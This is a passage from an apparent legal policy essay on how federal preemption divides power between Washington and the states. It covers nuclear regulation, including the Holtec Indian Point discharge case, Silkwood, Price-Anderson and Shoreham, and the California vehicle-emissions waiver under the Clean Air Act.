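Holtec sued in 2024, and Judge Karas ruled for the company in September 2025. He used a two-part test that a federal court in Minnesota had drawn from the Supreme Court's cases. Under the first part, a state law that regulates an activity section 2021(c) reserves to the NRC is preempted only if the state enacted it for nuclear safety. Under the second, any state law is preempted if it fails the effect test from *English*. The first part is narrower than *Pacific Gas*, which barred states from regulating reactor construction and operation even for reasons other than safety.

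New York argued that its ban did not cover a reserved activity. Karas agreed that the provision on dumping at sea did not apply, because the Hudson is not an "ocean or sea." But another provision covers the disposal of materials that the NRC considers hazardous enough to require a licence. The state replied that the water was too dilute to be hazardous. Karas rejected that reading because the provision applies whenever disposal needs a licence, even if a particular release is within safety limits. He therefore had to examine the state's purpose.

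Holtec's lawyers pointed to Harckham's first bill, but Karas declined to infer anything from a proposal that never became law, just as the Supreme Court had drawn no inference from California's failed ballot measure. The lawyers also argued that every economic harm the sponsors described came from fear of radiation, and the sponsors had more or less said so. Harckham told the Senate that news of the release "causes panic," and one speaker in the Assembly debate expected the psychological effect to hurt tourism and property values. But both sponsors repeatedly said that the bill was about economic harm, and Harckham cited subsection (k) and *Pacific Gas*.

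Karas called it "a close call" and could not conclude that New York had acted mainly for safety. He thought Vermont's legislators had hidden their real concern, while New York's had openly tried to do what they believed *Pacific Gas* allowed.

#### Why the effect test decided the case

New York still lost, because its ban took away a disposal method that federal rules allowed. Holtec would have had to choose another, such as mixing the water with clay and moving it by truck or train, letting it evaporate, or keeping it in tanks that need venting. Karas held that this choice was a decision about radiological safety levels and that the ban directly and substantially affected it.

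New York objected that Holtec had not shown any of the alternatives to be unsafe. Karas answered that this was the wrong question because the test concerns the effect on safety *decisions*, not on safety itself. He also found that the state had not shown the alternatives to be safe. Its evidence was a table of radiation doses from the plant's 2023 operations, which did not show what would happen if Holtec shipped the water by truck.

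Karas found it enough that Holtec would have to investigate other methods, choose one, make sure it met NRC rules and carry it out. This is a broad reading of *English*. Under it, courts could strike down almost any state rule that removes an option for handling nuclear waste, even if the rule makes nobody more or less safe. Karas also relied on a 2012 Federal Circuit decision about a Vermont requirement that a plant owner pay into a clean energy fund before building storage for spent fuel. That court reasoned that the payment could deter the owner from building the storage and so affect safety. A state that demands a bond for a new reactor might face the same argument, though spent-fuel storage is itself a safety measure and a new reactor is not.

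The result in *Holtec* is easier to defend than the court's broad reasoning. New York's ban applied only to radioactive substances and restricted where a federal licensee could put them, so it was much closer to Minnesota's discharge limits than to a minimum wage law.

#### The appeal

New York appealed to the Second Circuit in October 2025 (Goldberg, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*, 2025). The appeal was still pending on June 23, 2026, when Engineering News-Record reported that the judges would soon hear oral argument (*Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*). The same court decided *Entergy*, so it could revise its own approach to motive, or it could uphold the ruling based only on the law's effect, without addressing motive.

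Holtec has said the law could delay the end of its cleanup until 2041, according to Stempel's Reuters report on the ruling. But the day after it won, the company told a local oversight board that it had no near-term plans to release the water, according to the Peekskill Herald's *Legislators, officials, residents react to talk of nuclear expansion at Indian Point*.

Massachusetts has so far had more success against the same company. Holtec also owns the closed Pilgrim plant, and in September 2026 it lost an appeal over releasing water from the plant into Cape Cod Bay (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*). *MassDEP Blocks Holtec's Plan to Discharge Industrial Wastewater into Cape Cod Bay* (Haeffner, 2026) describes the blocked release as up to 1.1 million gallons of treated industrial wastewater. A state can more easily show that its law has a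 purpose other than radiation safety if the law restricts industrial wastewater of every kind. But the law would still remove a disposal option, and Cape Cod Bay, unlike the Hudson, is arguably part of the sea, where regulation of disposal is reserved to the federal government.

### Whether motive should matter

The case for examining motive is that states could otherwise evade federal law through careful drafting. The Second Circuit warned in *Entergy* that a legislature could nullify almost any unwelcome federal statute by publishing a committee report containing an acceptable reason. Heflin sees a similar risk in Gorsuch's approach. A state could regulate an activity that the Atomic Energy Act does not cover, even as a pretext, and the law would stand regardless of its effect on activities the Act does cover.

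The effect test removes part of that risk. New York lost under it even though its law had passed the inquiry into purpose, and Washington State would have lost without that inquiry. But the test is much less useful when a state decides whether to allow a plant, because a refusal has the same effect whatever the reason, as Justice Blackmun pointed out in 1983. If courts stopped asking about motive, they would have to either let states refuse reactors for any reason, as he proposed, or take away the power Congress left states to refuse them on economic grounds.

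The purpose test has been unpredictable. The Supreme Court accepted California's stated purpose, while the Tenth Circuit expected Utah to prove it had a reason other than safety. The Second Circuit checked Vermont's explanation against the electricity market and the legislative record, and Judge Karas relied mostly on what the sponsors of New York's law had said. A company planning a project that will last decades cannot easily tell which approach a court will take. Rassenfoss adds that the split in *Virginia Uranium* leaves appeals judges free to choose the reasoning that supports the result they prefer.

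Under this test, legislators also have a reason to watch what they say. Vermont's legislators hurt their case by openly discussing how to disguise their safety motive. Harckham's first memo raised a health risk, but his second left it out, and the second was the one that counted. Gorsuch's prediction that legislators would hide their motives therefore looks sound. His fear that they would have to testify did not come true in *Holtec*, which Karas decided from memos and transcripts.

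Safety and economic motives are also sometimes impossible to separate. Opponents of the Indian Point release called it a threat to the Hudson Valley's health, "literally and fiscally," in the words of WAMC's *New York challenges federal ruling allowing wastewater dumping at Indian Point* (2025). If buyers avoid a riverside town because they fear radiation, its homeowners lose money. If courts count that loss as economic, a state can find an economic reason for nearly any safety law, but counting it as a safety concern prevents the state from protecting residents against a loss that may occur even when the water is harmless.

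Courts could reduce these problems by considering a law's effect first and its motive only if the law passes that test. They could also give more weight to whether the state's economic explanation fits the facts, as the Second Circuit did when it looked at how Vermont's utilities bought power, because legislators can change what they say more easily than they can change a market. Karas relied on the sponsors' statements, but he could have asked New York how Indian Point's decades of tritium releases into the Hudson had affected property values.

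## State powers over nuclear risk and what the division produced

States can influence nuclear risk in some ways that courts do not review for motive. They can take over regulation of certain radioactive materials by agreement with the NRC, and juries applying state law can make nuclear companies pay millions of dollars. New York also helped close two nuclear plants without ordering either to shut down.

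### Agreement States

Most of the materials that Agreement States regulate are radioactive sources in hospitals, universities and factories. States already regulated X-ray machines and natural radiation such as radon, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States*, so they had some of the expertise they needed.

To join, a state submits its laws, regulations and procedures, along with information about its staff. The NRC must find that the program is adequate to protect public health and safety and compatible with the federal program. If it does, the statute requires it to sign the agreement. Compatible state rules follow the same standards as the NRC's, though their specific requirements may differ somewhat. For waste from uranium mills, the U.S. Code allows state standards to be stricter than the federal ones but not weaker.

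The NRC can take back its authority by suspending or ending an agreement, after notice and a chance for a hearing, if public safety requires it or the state has not met the statute's conditions. In an emergency it can act without a hearing, but only if the state has failed to deal with the danger within a reasonable time, and only while the emergency lasts. A state can also return its authority to the NRC, as Idaho did in 1991.

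Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962. The current review system dates from 1995 and grew out of congressional hearings two years earlier, according to the Organization of Agreement States. Teams of federal and state staff judge state programs and the NRC's own by the same criteria, including staffing, inspection quality and incident response.

In March 2026 states administered 14,916 of the country's 16,740 radioactive materials licences, or 89 percent (Giantelli, *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses*, 2026). Indiana became the 41st Agreement State that September and took over about 213 more (*Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight*, 2026). Governor Mike Braun said that more state control created an opportunity for "more reliable and affordable power" (gHale, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*,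 2026), but the agreement does not cover any power plants.

The arrangement evidently suits both sides, since so many states have joined, but that is weak evidence about safety. Sarah Sanderlin, who chaired the Agreement States' association, told the NRC's commissioners that states lacked staff, training, experts and resources, and that these shortages had left gaps in many programs. Federal reviews will probably also become less frequent. The NRC's backgrounder gives an average of one review per state every four years, while Giantelli's revised schedule projects 35 reviews from fiscal 2026 through 2030, too few to cover all 41 states even once.

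### Silkwood and the power of juries

A state needs the NRC's consent to regulate even a hospital's radioactive sources. It does not need consent to let injured people sue.

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors detected plutonium on her body and then in her apartment, and many of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died in an unrelated car crash the following week.

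Silkwood's father sued Kerr-McGee under Oklahoma law. The company agreed that the plutonium had come from its plant, but nobody established how it had reached her. The jury rejected the company's claim that she had taken it deliberately. Federal investigators found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The trial judge told jurors that federal standards did not bind them. They awarded $505,000 for the harm and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

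The appeals court threw out the punitive award because it saw little difference between that and a state safety law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice White, who had written *Pacific Gas* the year before, pointed out that the 1954 Act gave injured people no federal remedy, and he found it hard to believe that Congress had silently removed their state remedies. Congress had limited the industry's liability in 1957 because companies feared ruinous state lawsuits, and in 1966 a congressional committee declined to replace state injury law with a federal version.

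White conceded that exclusive federal safety regulation fits poorly with damages under state law, but concluded that Congress had chosen "to tolerate whatever tension there was between them." Courts reviewing a damages award should therefore ask whether it irreconcilably conflicts with a federal standard or frustrates a federal objective, not whether it falls within the federal field of nuclear safety.

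The dissenters replied that punitive damages are also a form of regulation. Justice Blackmun accepted awards that compensate victims, because a company can pay for injuries and keep following federal standards. Punitive damages, he argued, are meant to change how the plant operates. The $10 million award was 100 times the largest fine the NRC could impose for a single violation. A company that kept meeting only the federal standard could expect larger and larger awards until it adopted the jury's standard. Justice Powell objected that Congress had kept state regulators out because the subject was too technical for them, and the Court was now giving it to untrained jurors.

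The dissenters are right about incentives, and White barely disputed the point. His better argument is historical. Congress may choose an untidy arrangement, and the record suggests it did. Kerr-McGee never paid the $10 million. The Court sent the case back for further proceedings, and the company settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

### How Price-Anderson caps and channels liability

The liability law White relied on, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, governs accidents at commercial reactors but did not cover Kerr-McGee's plant at the time. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the law's liability cap with encouraging private investment in nuclear power.

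Under the original Act, a reactor owner might have to buy up to $60 million of private insurance. The federal government would cover the next $500 million, and nobody owed anything beyond that. Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each site carries $500 million of insurance. If damage exceeds that sum, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. The insurance and contributions total about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a permitted surcharge. Liability is capped at that total, and any further compensation would depend on Congress.

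The Act also channels liability, so the same pool pays whether the fault lies with the operator, a parts supplier or someone else. In *Smith v. General Elec. Co.* (1996), a federal court in Massachusetts said the purpose was rapid and adequate compensation, and noted critics' complaint that the cap and the channeling together shielded the industry from full responsibility for a catastrophe. In return, companies must give up several defenses after an accident that the NRC classes as extraordinary, so victims need not prove negligence.

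In 1988, Congress turned lawsuits over nuclear incidents into a federal claim, the "public liability action," and applied the change to pending suits over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Courts still decide these claims under state law unless it is inconsistent with the Act's liability provisions. The Third Circuit held that punitive damages remained available in the Three Mile Island suits, according to ELR's *In re TMI* (1995). Congress had by then barred such damages where the federal government would have to pay them, removing an absurdity that Blackmun had pointed out in *Silkwood*.

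Most appeals courts have nevertheless returned to the federal government much of the power that *Silkwood* left to juries. One such ruling, summarized in an NRC (1994) staff paper, made federal regulations "the sole measure" of a nuclear company's duty. Under that approach, a jury can decide whether a plant broke federal limits and whether the radiation caused an illness, but it cannot hold the plant to a stricter state standard.

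The Eighth Circuit took the opposite view in 2025, letting two sisters rely on state standards of care in a suit over radioactive contamination near St. Louis. The same court had ruled in 1971 that Minnesota could not set its own limits on a reactor's discharges. The federal government called the new ruling "erroneous" but advised the Supreme Court not to take the case yet, as Mealey's reported in *U.S. Says Now Is Not The Time For High Court Review* (2026). The justices declined it in May 2026, so what a nuclear company owes its neighbors now depends partly on where they live. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026) counts five appeals courts disagreeing with the Eighth Circuit, while the National Law Review counts three.

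### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how much a state can do without regulating reactor safety. The Long Island Lighting Company began building it in the early 1970s. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each reactor and expected state and local governments to help write and carry out those plans. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

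The county's refusal was plainly about radiation, and a county law to the same effect would have failed under *Pacific Gas*. But the county had only declined to help, and a federal court held in 1985 that federal law did not require its help. That result fits the later rule from *Murphy* that the federal government may not issue direct orders to state governments.

The company wrote its own emergency plan, in which its employees would do the work of police and other officials. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so it could approve such plans. It assumed that officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell the plant to a state authority for one dollar, in return for rate increases that would keep the company solvent. Shoreham never entered commercial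 operation, and Long Island's electricity customers paid for most of its cost of more than $5 billion.

Seabrook, in New Hampshire, helps explain the outcome at Shoreham. Massachusetts, whose border lies within ten miles of Seabrook, also refused to join emergency planning. The NRC licensed the plant under the new rule in 1990, though its main owner had gone bankrupt by then, and it is still running. A refusal to plan could therefore delay a reactor at great expense, but after 1987 it could not stop one. New York, which opposed Shoreham, also controlled the company's electricity rates, and that gave the state a way to stop the plant.

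### Indian Point

At the NRC, New York opposed renewing the federal licences of Indian Point, the Hudson River plant whose wastewater later led to the discharge case. In 2010 it refused a water-quality certificate that the federal Clean Water Act required for renewal, partly because the plant's cooling system killed fish. It also claimed a right to review the renewal under federal coastal law. Congress had given states these powers over water and coasts, so New York did not need to disguise a safety rule as something else.

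New York and New Jersey also joined a successful challenge to the NRC's assumptions about nuclear waste. The 2012 ruling led to a two-year pause in federal licensing decisions, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Although the NRC had exclusive authority over safety, states could still sue it for failing to follow federal law.

In 2017 Indian Point's owner, Entergy, agreed with New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper to close the plant by 2021, and the state dropped its objections in exchange. Entergy mainly blamed low electricity prices, which had also driven its decision to close Vermont Yankee. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because New York had begun subsidizing its upstate reactors in 2016 to keep them open but did not subsidize Indian Point. The state's opposition and the weak market both pushed toward closure, and nobody can say with confidence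 how long the plant would have lasted under only one of these pressures.

Natural gas plants replaced most of Indian Point's output, so the region exchanged a small nuclear risk for more air pollution and carbon emissions. New York was free to make that tradeoff, which the NRC had no power to weigh.

### Bans and their repeal

At least sixteen states have restricted new reactors at some point. Several followed California's 1976 law in withholding approval until there was a federal solution to waste disposal. Others required a vote of the legislature or the public, and Minnesota banned new plants outright.

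At least six of the sixteen states have since repealed their limits. Wisconsin did so in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois first allowed small reactors and then, in January 2026, large ones. In April 2026, New Jersey ended what K&L Gates calls a "de facto moratorium" of fifty years. New York now wants to build about five gigawatts of nuclear capacity, several times what Indian Point's last reactor produced.

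The waste problem that justified many of these bans is no closer to a solution. According to Legis1's summary of a recent report, reactor sites held about 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel in May 2026, roughly twelve times the amount in the early 1980s. But the states' view of their need for electricity changed, especially for electricity from carbon-free sources. The division of powers let each state reconsider its ban without asking the NRC or waiting for other states.

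The bans probably prevented few reactors. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, in states with or without bans, and they cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973.

### Why American reactors became expensive

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on cost, with a breakdown of five decades of American construction costs. Later plants of the same design cost more than the first, although costs usually fall as builders repeat a design. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, tasks took workers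 up to thirteen times as long as the industry had expected.

Federal safety rules did add to costs. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to plants already under construction, and delay was very expensive while interest rates were high. But a single national regulator made these decisions, so they count against the idea that one set of rules is enough to keep costs down. Reactor designs also varied despite the uniform safety law, because dozens of utilities were ordering their own variants from several manufacturers.

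Evidence from other countries does not give a simple answer either, since construction costs have both risen and fallen under national control. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose steeply in the United States and fell steadily in South Korea. Costs also rose in France, where one state-owned utility built a largely standardized fleet under national control, though later research using audited accounts found a smaller increase than earlier work had.

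The division between Washington and the states explains very little of the American increase. The clearest example of its effect is Shoreham, where the fight over emergency planning left a nearly finished plant idle while interest accumulated, but the project was already years late and far over budget before the county withdrew. State utility commissions also made utilities warier of nuclear projects in the 1980s by refusing to let them recover billions of dollars of construction spending, though these refusals were more a response to overruns than a cause of them.

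Georgia and South Carolina, which both wanted new reactors, offer the best recent test of whether state opposition explains the problems of nuclear projects. Both states let utilities charge customers for new plants before they were finished. Georgia's two reactors at Vogtle came in about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. South Carolina's utilities abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Since neither state was hostile to its project, a friendlier division of power would not have prevented these outcomes.

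### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record

Fu and Phillips-Robins trace the 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission to safety concerns after accidents such as the fatal one at an Idaho test reactor in 1961 and the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966. After the breakup, the officials who judged reactor safety were no longer also responsible for the industry's growth.

Separation did not immediately make the new agency a good regulator. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island concluded in 1979 that the NRC, as then organized, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. The agency and the industry changed substantially afterwards, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since. That record is consistent with the case for federal expertise, but it cannot show that exclusive federal control was necessary, because no state ever ran a stricter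 system alongside the federal one.

Critics of the NRC now make the opposite complaint, that it is a bottleneck. President Trump's May 2025 order on the agency noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. A developer that finds the process too slow cannot turn to a state regulator.

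However, the figure in the order is weaker evidence than it seems. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so the NRC had almost nothing to approve for decades. When applications resumed, it licensed fourteen large reactors at eight sites between 2012 and 2018. Only the two at Vogtle were completed, because the other twelve were not economical. Slow licensing is a more serious obstacle for companies with new designs, which must spend heavily on an application before they have anything to sell.

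Congress responded to the complaint with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC not to unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The Act also encourages nuclear exports (Holt 2026, *Nuclear Energy*). Trump's order then set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. In June 2025 he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. Legis1 reports that the NRC approved a new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026.

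These reforms may well shorten reviews. They also bring the promotion and regulation of nuclear power closer together again, half a century after Congress separated them, and make the agency more responsive to a president who wants reactors built quickly. If federal safety rules become weaker as a result, states cannot set stricter ones of their own.

According to Legis1, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop the principle that companies must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," even when they are already within the numerical limits. The trial judge in *Silkwood* relied on that principle when he upheld the punitive award, reasoning that a company could not prove it had met such a duty just by staying under a fixed amount. If the NRC drops the principle, a state could not impose it on a reactor, though a jury in the Eighth Circuit might still find a company negligent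 for ignoring it. Cassel (2026) reported in *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* that Indiana took over its licences while the NRC was rewriting its radiation rules. Indiana could keep the principle for hospitals and factories only if the NRC still considered the state's program compatible.

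## How the California emissions waiver works

In 1967 Congress preempted state emissions standards for new vehicles but let California seek a waiver. In 1977 it let other states copy California's rules.

### The bargain of 1965 to 1967

California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did. In 1959 its legislature directed the state's health director to decide by February 1960 how much exhaust pollution was compatible with public health, including "prevention of irritation to the senses." The standards that followed in the 1960s were the country's first for vehicle emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025).

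In 1965, Congress let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare set national emission standards. The law had no preemption clause, and several states started their own programs. Carmakers feared having to satisfy fifty states as well as the federal government. Judge MacKinnon of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described Congress's response in *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), known as *MEMA I*.

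The Senate's 1967 bill also began without a preemption clause. Manufacturers insisted that mass production required a single national standard, while California refused to give up its right to set stricter ones. Senator Murphy of California persuaded the committee to preempt every state except his. The committee expected the exception to help both Californians, who had unusual local conditions, and the rest of the country, which could learn from the state's experiments. Murphy told the Senate that California would be "a testing agent for various types of controls."

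A House committee nearly undid the compromise after manufacturers convinced it that two sets of rules would be a heavy burden. It rewrote the clause to say that the Secretary "may" waive preemption "upon a showing by California" that its standards were stricter. California would then have had to persuade the Secretary each time. On the House floor, Representative Moss, a Californian, proposed restoring the Senate's wording. The House agreed after debating whether the state should have to justify every rule to Washington.

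Congress preempted state emissions standards on the strength of manufacturers' predictions that conflicting state laws would cause chaos. That chaos never occurred, because preemption was already law by the time the first federal standards applied, in the 1968 model year. Fu and Phillips-Robins would have advised waiting until state laws had begun to conflict.

### What section 209 forbids and allows

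The U.S. Code's *Retention of State authority* generally leaves states free to regulate air pollution, with a few exceptions, including new vehicles. Section 209 of the Clean Air Act, codified as *State standards*, sets out the exception for new vehicles. Subsection (a) bars state and local governments from adopting or trying to enforce "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles or engines. States also may not require an emissions inspection or approval before a new car is first sold or registered.

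States keep their power to regulate how people use cars already on the road, and the Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pay up to two-thirds of the cost of state inspection and testing programs.

Subsection (b) creates the waiver, which covers only states that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966. The subsection does not name California, but California was the only state that met this condition. The 1967 congressional record includes the concession that "the situation may change," but no other state can now qualify because the deadline has passed.

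California first determines that its standards, taken "in the aggregate," will protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal standards. Until 1977, each California standard had to be stricter than its federal counterpart. This was a problem because California considered nitrogen oxides a worse threat than carbon monoxide, and manufacturers might not have been able to build a device that met both California's strict nitrogen oxide limit and the strict federal carbon monoxide limit. The aggregate test lets California accept somewhat more carbon monoxide in exchange for less nitrogen oxide.

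Congress also provided that a vehicle meeting California's standards under a waiver counts as meeting the federal ones. Otherwise the car would still have had to meet the federal carbon monoxide limit, and California could not have made the trade. Federal standards are therefore a floor for California's program as a whole but not for each pollutant.

EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that:

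1. California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, which roughly means that it had no reasonable basis;
2. California does not need its standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions"; or
3. the standards and their enforcement procedures are inconsistent with section 202(a), under which EPA sets its own vehicle standards.

Section 202(a) requires EPA to consider technology, cost and the time manufacturers need. Consistency with it depends mostly on whether manufacturers can build compliant vehicles by the deadline at a tolerable cost. The D.C. Circuit read "cost" narrowly in *MEMA I*, reasoning that Congress had wanted to avoid doubling or tripling the price of a car but had not asked EPA to weigh every social cost of cleaner air.

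The condition about need is less clear, because California's smog might justify a separate program without justifying every standard in it. AFPM, a trade group for oil refiners, argues that EPA should examine the particular standards in an application, not just the "program as a whole." The choice matters most for greenhouse gases, which mix throughout the atmosphere and so are not a distinctly Californian problem like Los Angeles smog.

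When California applies for a waiver, EPA announces a public hearing and a comment period, reviews what it receives and publishes a decision. California may not enforce its standards until EPA approves them. The Congressional Research Service counted more than a hundred requests up to 2025 and only one denial. Section 209 has no procedure for revoking a waiver, but there have still been disputes over existing waivers. In September 2026, California won a preliminary injunction in a case about four of them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

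Under a 1990 law, California also needs EPA's permission to set emission standards for engines that do not power road vehicles, such as those in harbor craft. The conditions are nearly the same as for road vehicles. Congress barred all states, including California, from setting standards for new locomotives and for new construction and farm engines under 175 horsepower.

### Who has to prove what

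*MEMA I* began with a dispute about maintenance. Before selling a new model, a manufacturer puts a prototype through a durability test to show that its emission controls will last. Staff at the California Air Resources Board, which writes the state's vehicle standards, found that cars on the road were polluting more than the tests had predicted, partly because owners maintained them badly. In 1977 the board limited how much maintenance a manufacturer could require of owners. For example, a company could require spark plug service no more than once every 30,000 miles. The board hoped the limits would lead companies to make more durable parts. EPA granted a waiver in 1978, and manufacturers and the parts industry sued.

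The D.C. Circuit held that a waiver's opponents must prove that California does not qualify, rejecting the companies' argument that the state had to prove that it does. Under section 209, EPA "shall" waive preemption once California has made its determination and EPA has held a hearing, unless EPA makes one of the three findings against the state. EPA presumes that the state's rules qualify and does not have to find that California is right. Judge MacKinnon added that the industry had already lost this argument in 1967, when the House rejected the wording that would have put the burden on California.

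How much proof opponents of a waiver need depends on what they are trying to show. In *MEMA I*, they needed "clear and compelling evidence" that California's maintenance rules made its emission standards less protective, but they only had to show that the rules were more likely than not technologically infeasible. The court did not decide how much proof other waiver disputes require, including disputes over whether California needs a standard.

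The companies' evidence was weak. General Motors had told EPA of its "belief" that the maintenance rules might weaken protection, but it offered no data. On feasibility, the companies had not challenged the same maintenance limits for prototypes, so they were left arguing that they could build a prototype that lasted through the test but not a car that lasted in ordinary use. That argument had some basis, since a mileage test cannot reproduce years of bad weather, but the court upheld the waiver.

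EPA had also classified the maintenance limits as enforcement procedures, and the court agreed. It held that a "standard" in section 209 is a numerical limit, such as 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A rule that helps ensure cars meet the standard is an enforcement procedure, and once EPA has approved the standard, it does not ask whether California also needs each procedure. Otherwise California could rarely get such a rule approved, because a rule about changing spark plugs, for example, is not by itself a response to extraordinary air pollution.

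The companies also wanted EPA to consider whether California's rules violated the Constitution or harmed competition. The court held that EPA had no duty to do so, because its role in a waiver proceeding is narrow. A manufacturer that simply thinks a rule is unwise can challenge it in California's courts.

In *MEMA I*, both EPA and the court showed deference that protected the waiver. EPA left California wide discretion over how to protect its residents, and the court would uphold EPA's decision if it had a rational basis. The court would also accept any reasonable EPA interpretation of section 209. Judges can no longer defer in that way, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that they must decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies on evidence, which could hurt California if EPA refused a waiver for a plausible factual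 reason.

### How other states copy California

Other states had to accept the federal standards until 1977, when Congress added section 177, which appears in the U.S. Code as *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*. It lets a state adopt California's vehicle standards if EPA has approved the state's plan for areas that do not meet federal air quality standards. The state's vehicle standards must be identical to California standards that have a waiver for the same model year. California and the other state must both adopt the standards at least two years before that model year begins, which gives manufacturers time to prepare.

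A state adopting California's rules under section 177 does not need EPA's permission. It can choose which rules to adopt, such as those for cars but not those for heavy trucks. According to the Congressional Research Service, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the rules by April 2025.

In 1990 Congress made the protection for manufacturers more explicit. A section 177 state may not restrict sales of a vehicle that California has certified as meeting its standards. It also may not take any action that has the effect of creating a "third vehicle," one that differs from the version certified in California. For example, Maine would create a third vehicle if it copied every California limit but tested cars at a much lower temperature, and manufacturers had to redesign their engines to pass.

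This limits the number of versions, but a section 177 state cannot adapt the rules to its own climate or roads. Its voters can vote out the legislators who decided to follow California, but not the California officials who write the rules.

### When a purchase rule is a standard

In 2000 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area tried to clean up vehicle fleets by regulating what their operators could buy. Its six rules covered street sweepers, buses, garbage trucks, airport shuttles and other fleets. Operators adding or replacing vehicles had to choose ones that ran on alternative fuels or, under some rules, met certain low emission limits. Because manufacturers could still sell any vehicle California had certified, a district court and then the Ninth Circuit held that the rules were not "standards" and that section 209 did not preempt them.

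The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). Justice Scalia wrote that a requirement about a vehicle's emissions is a standard whether the government enforces it against the manufacturer or the buyer, because a right to sell a car means little if nobody may buy it. The Los Angeles rules affected only some buyers, but he reasoned that if one district could adopt such rules, every district could, and together the rules would undo the national scheme.

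*MEMA I* had also distinguished a standard from the means of enforcing it, which left California's maintenance rules with fewer conditions to meet. Under the same distinction, the Los Angeles agency could not avoid preemption by enforcing an emission limit against a different group of people.

Justice Souter, the lone dissenter, started from the presumption against preemption and the debates of the 1960s. He read those debates to mean that Congress had wanted to stop states from dictating what manufacturers could build. At a 1965 hearing, for instance, Senator Muskie had asked whether a manufacturer could produce cars "meeting 50 standards." Souter thought that a rule that applied only when suitable vehicles were already on the market did not force anyone to build a new one. Scalia replied that the government was creating the demand for those vehicles, so manufacturers would still be under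 pressure to supply them. Souter's history is convincing, but section 209 has no exception for rules aimed at buyers, and the majority's reading fits the text better.

The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back without striking down all six rules. It left lower courts to consider, among other things, whether a government could set rules for its own purchases and whether section 209 applied to leases and used vehicles. It also suggested that voluntary incentives might be lawful. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit upheld the parts of the rules that told state and local agencies what to buy, reasoning that a government choosing its own vehicles acts as a customer. It left the rules for other fleets to the district court.

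### The separate ban on state fuel economy rules

A waiver lifts only the ban in section 209. Congress enacted a second ban in 1975. While a federal fuel economy standard is in effect, a state may not adopt or enforce a law "related to fuel economy standards" for the cars that standard covers. States may set fuel economy requirements for vehicles they obtain for their own use, but this ban has no waiver for California.

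A limit on nitrogen oxides raises few problems under this clause because manufacturers can meet it with better exhaust treatment. A limit on carbon dioxide is harder to defend because burning a gallon of gasoline produces a nearly fixed amount of it, so a gasoline car can emit less per mile only by using less fuel. In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. Such a law looks very much "related to" fuel economy, and courts usually read that phrase broadly. California's best answer is that the Clean Air Act allows it to regulate air pollutants, which include greenhouse gases under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

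Federal agencies have changed their position on whether federal law preempts state limits on greenhouse gases from cars. In 2019 EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel economy standards, announced that federal law preempted both those limits and state requirements to sell zero-emission vehicles. NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Preemption* later repealed the agency's part of that action in full. Two district courts had declined to find preemption, but a trade group, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, argues that they were wrong. A valid waiver may therefore not be enough to protect a California rule on carbon dioxide.

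### An invented application, step by step

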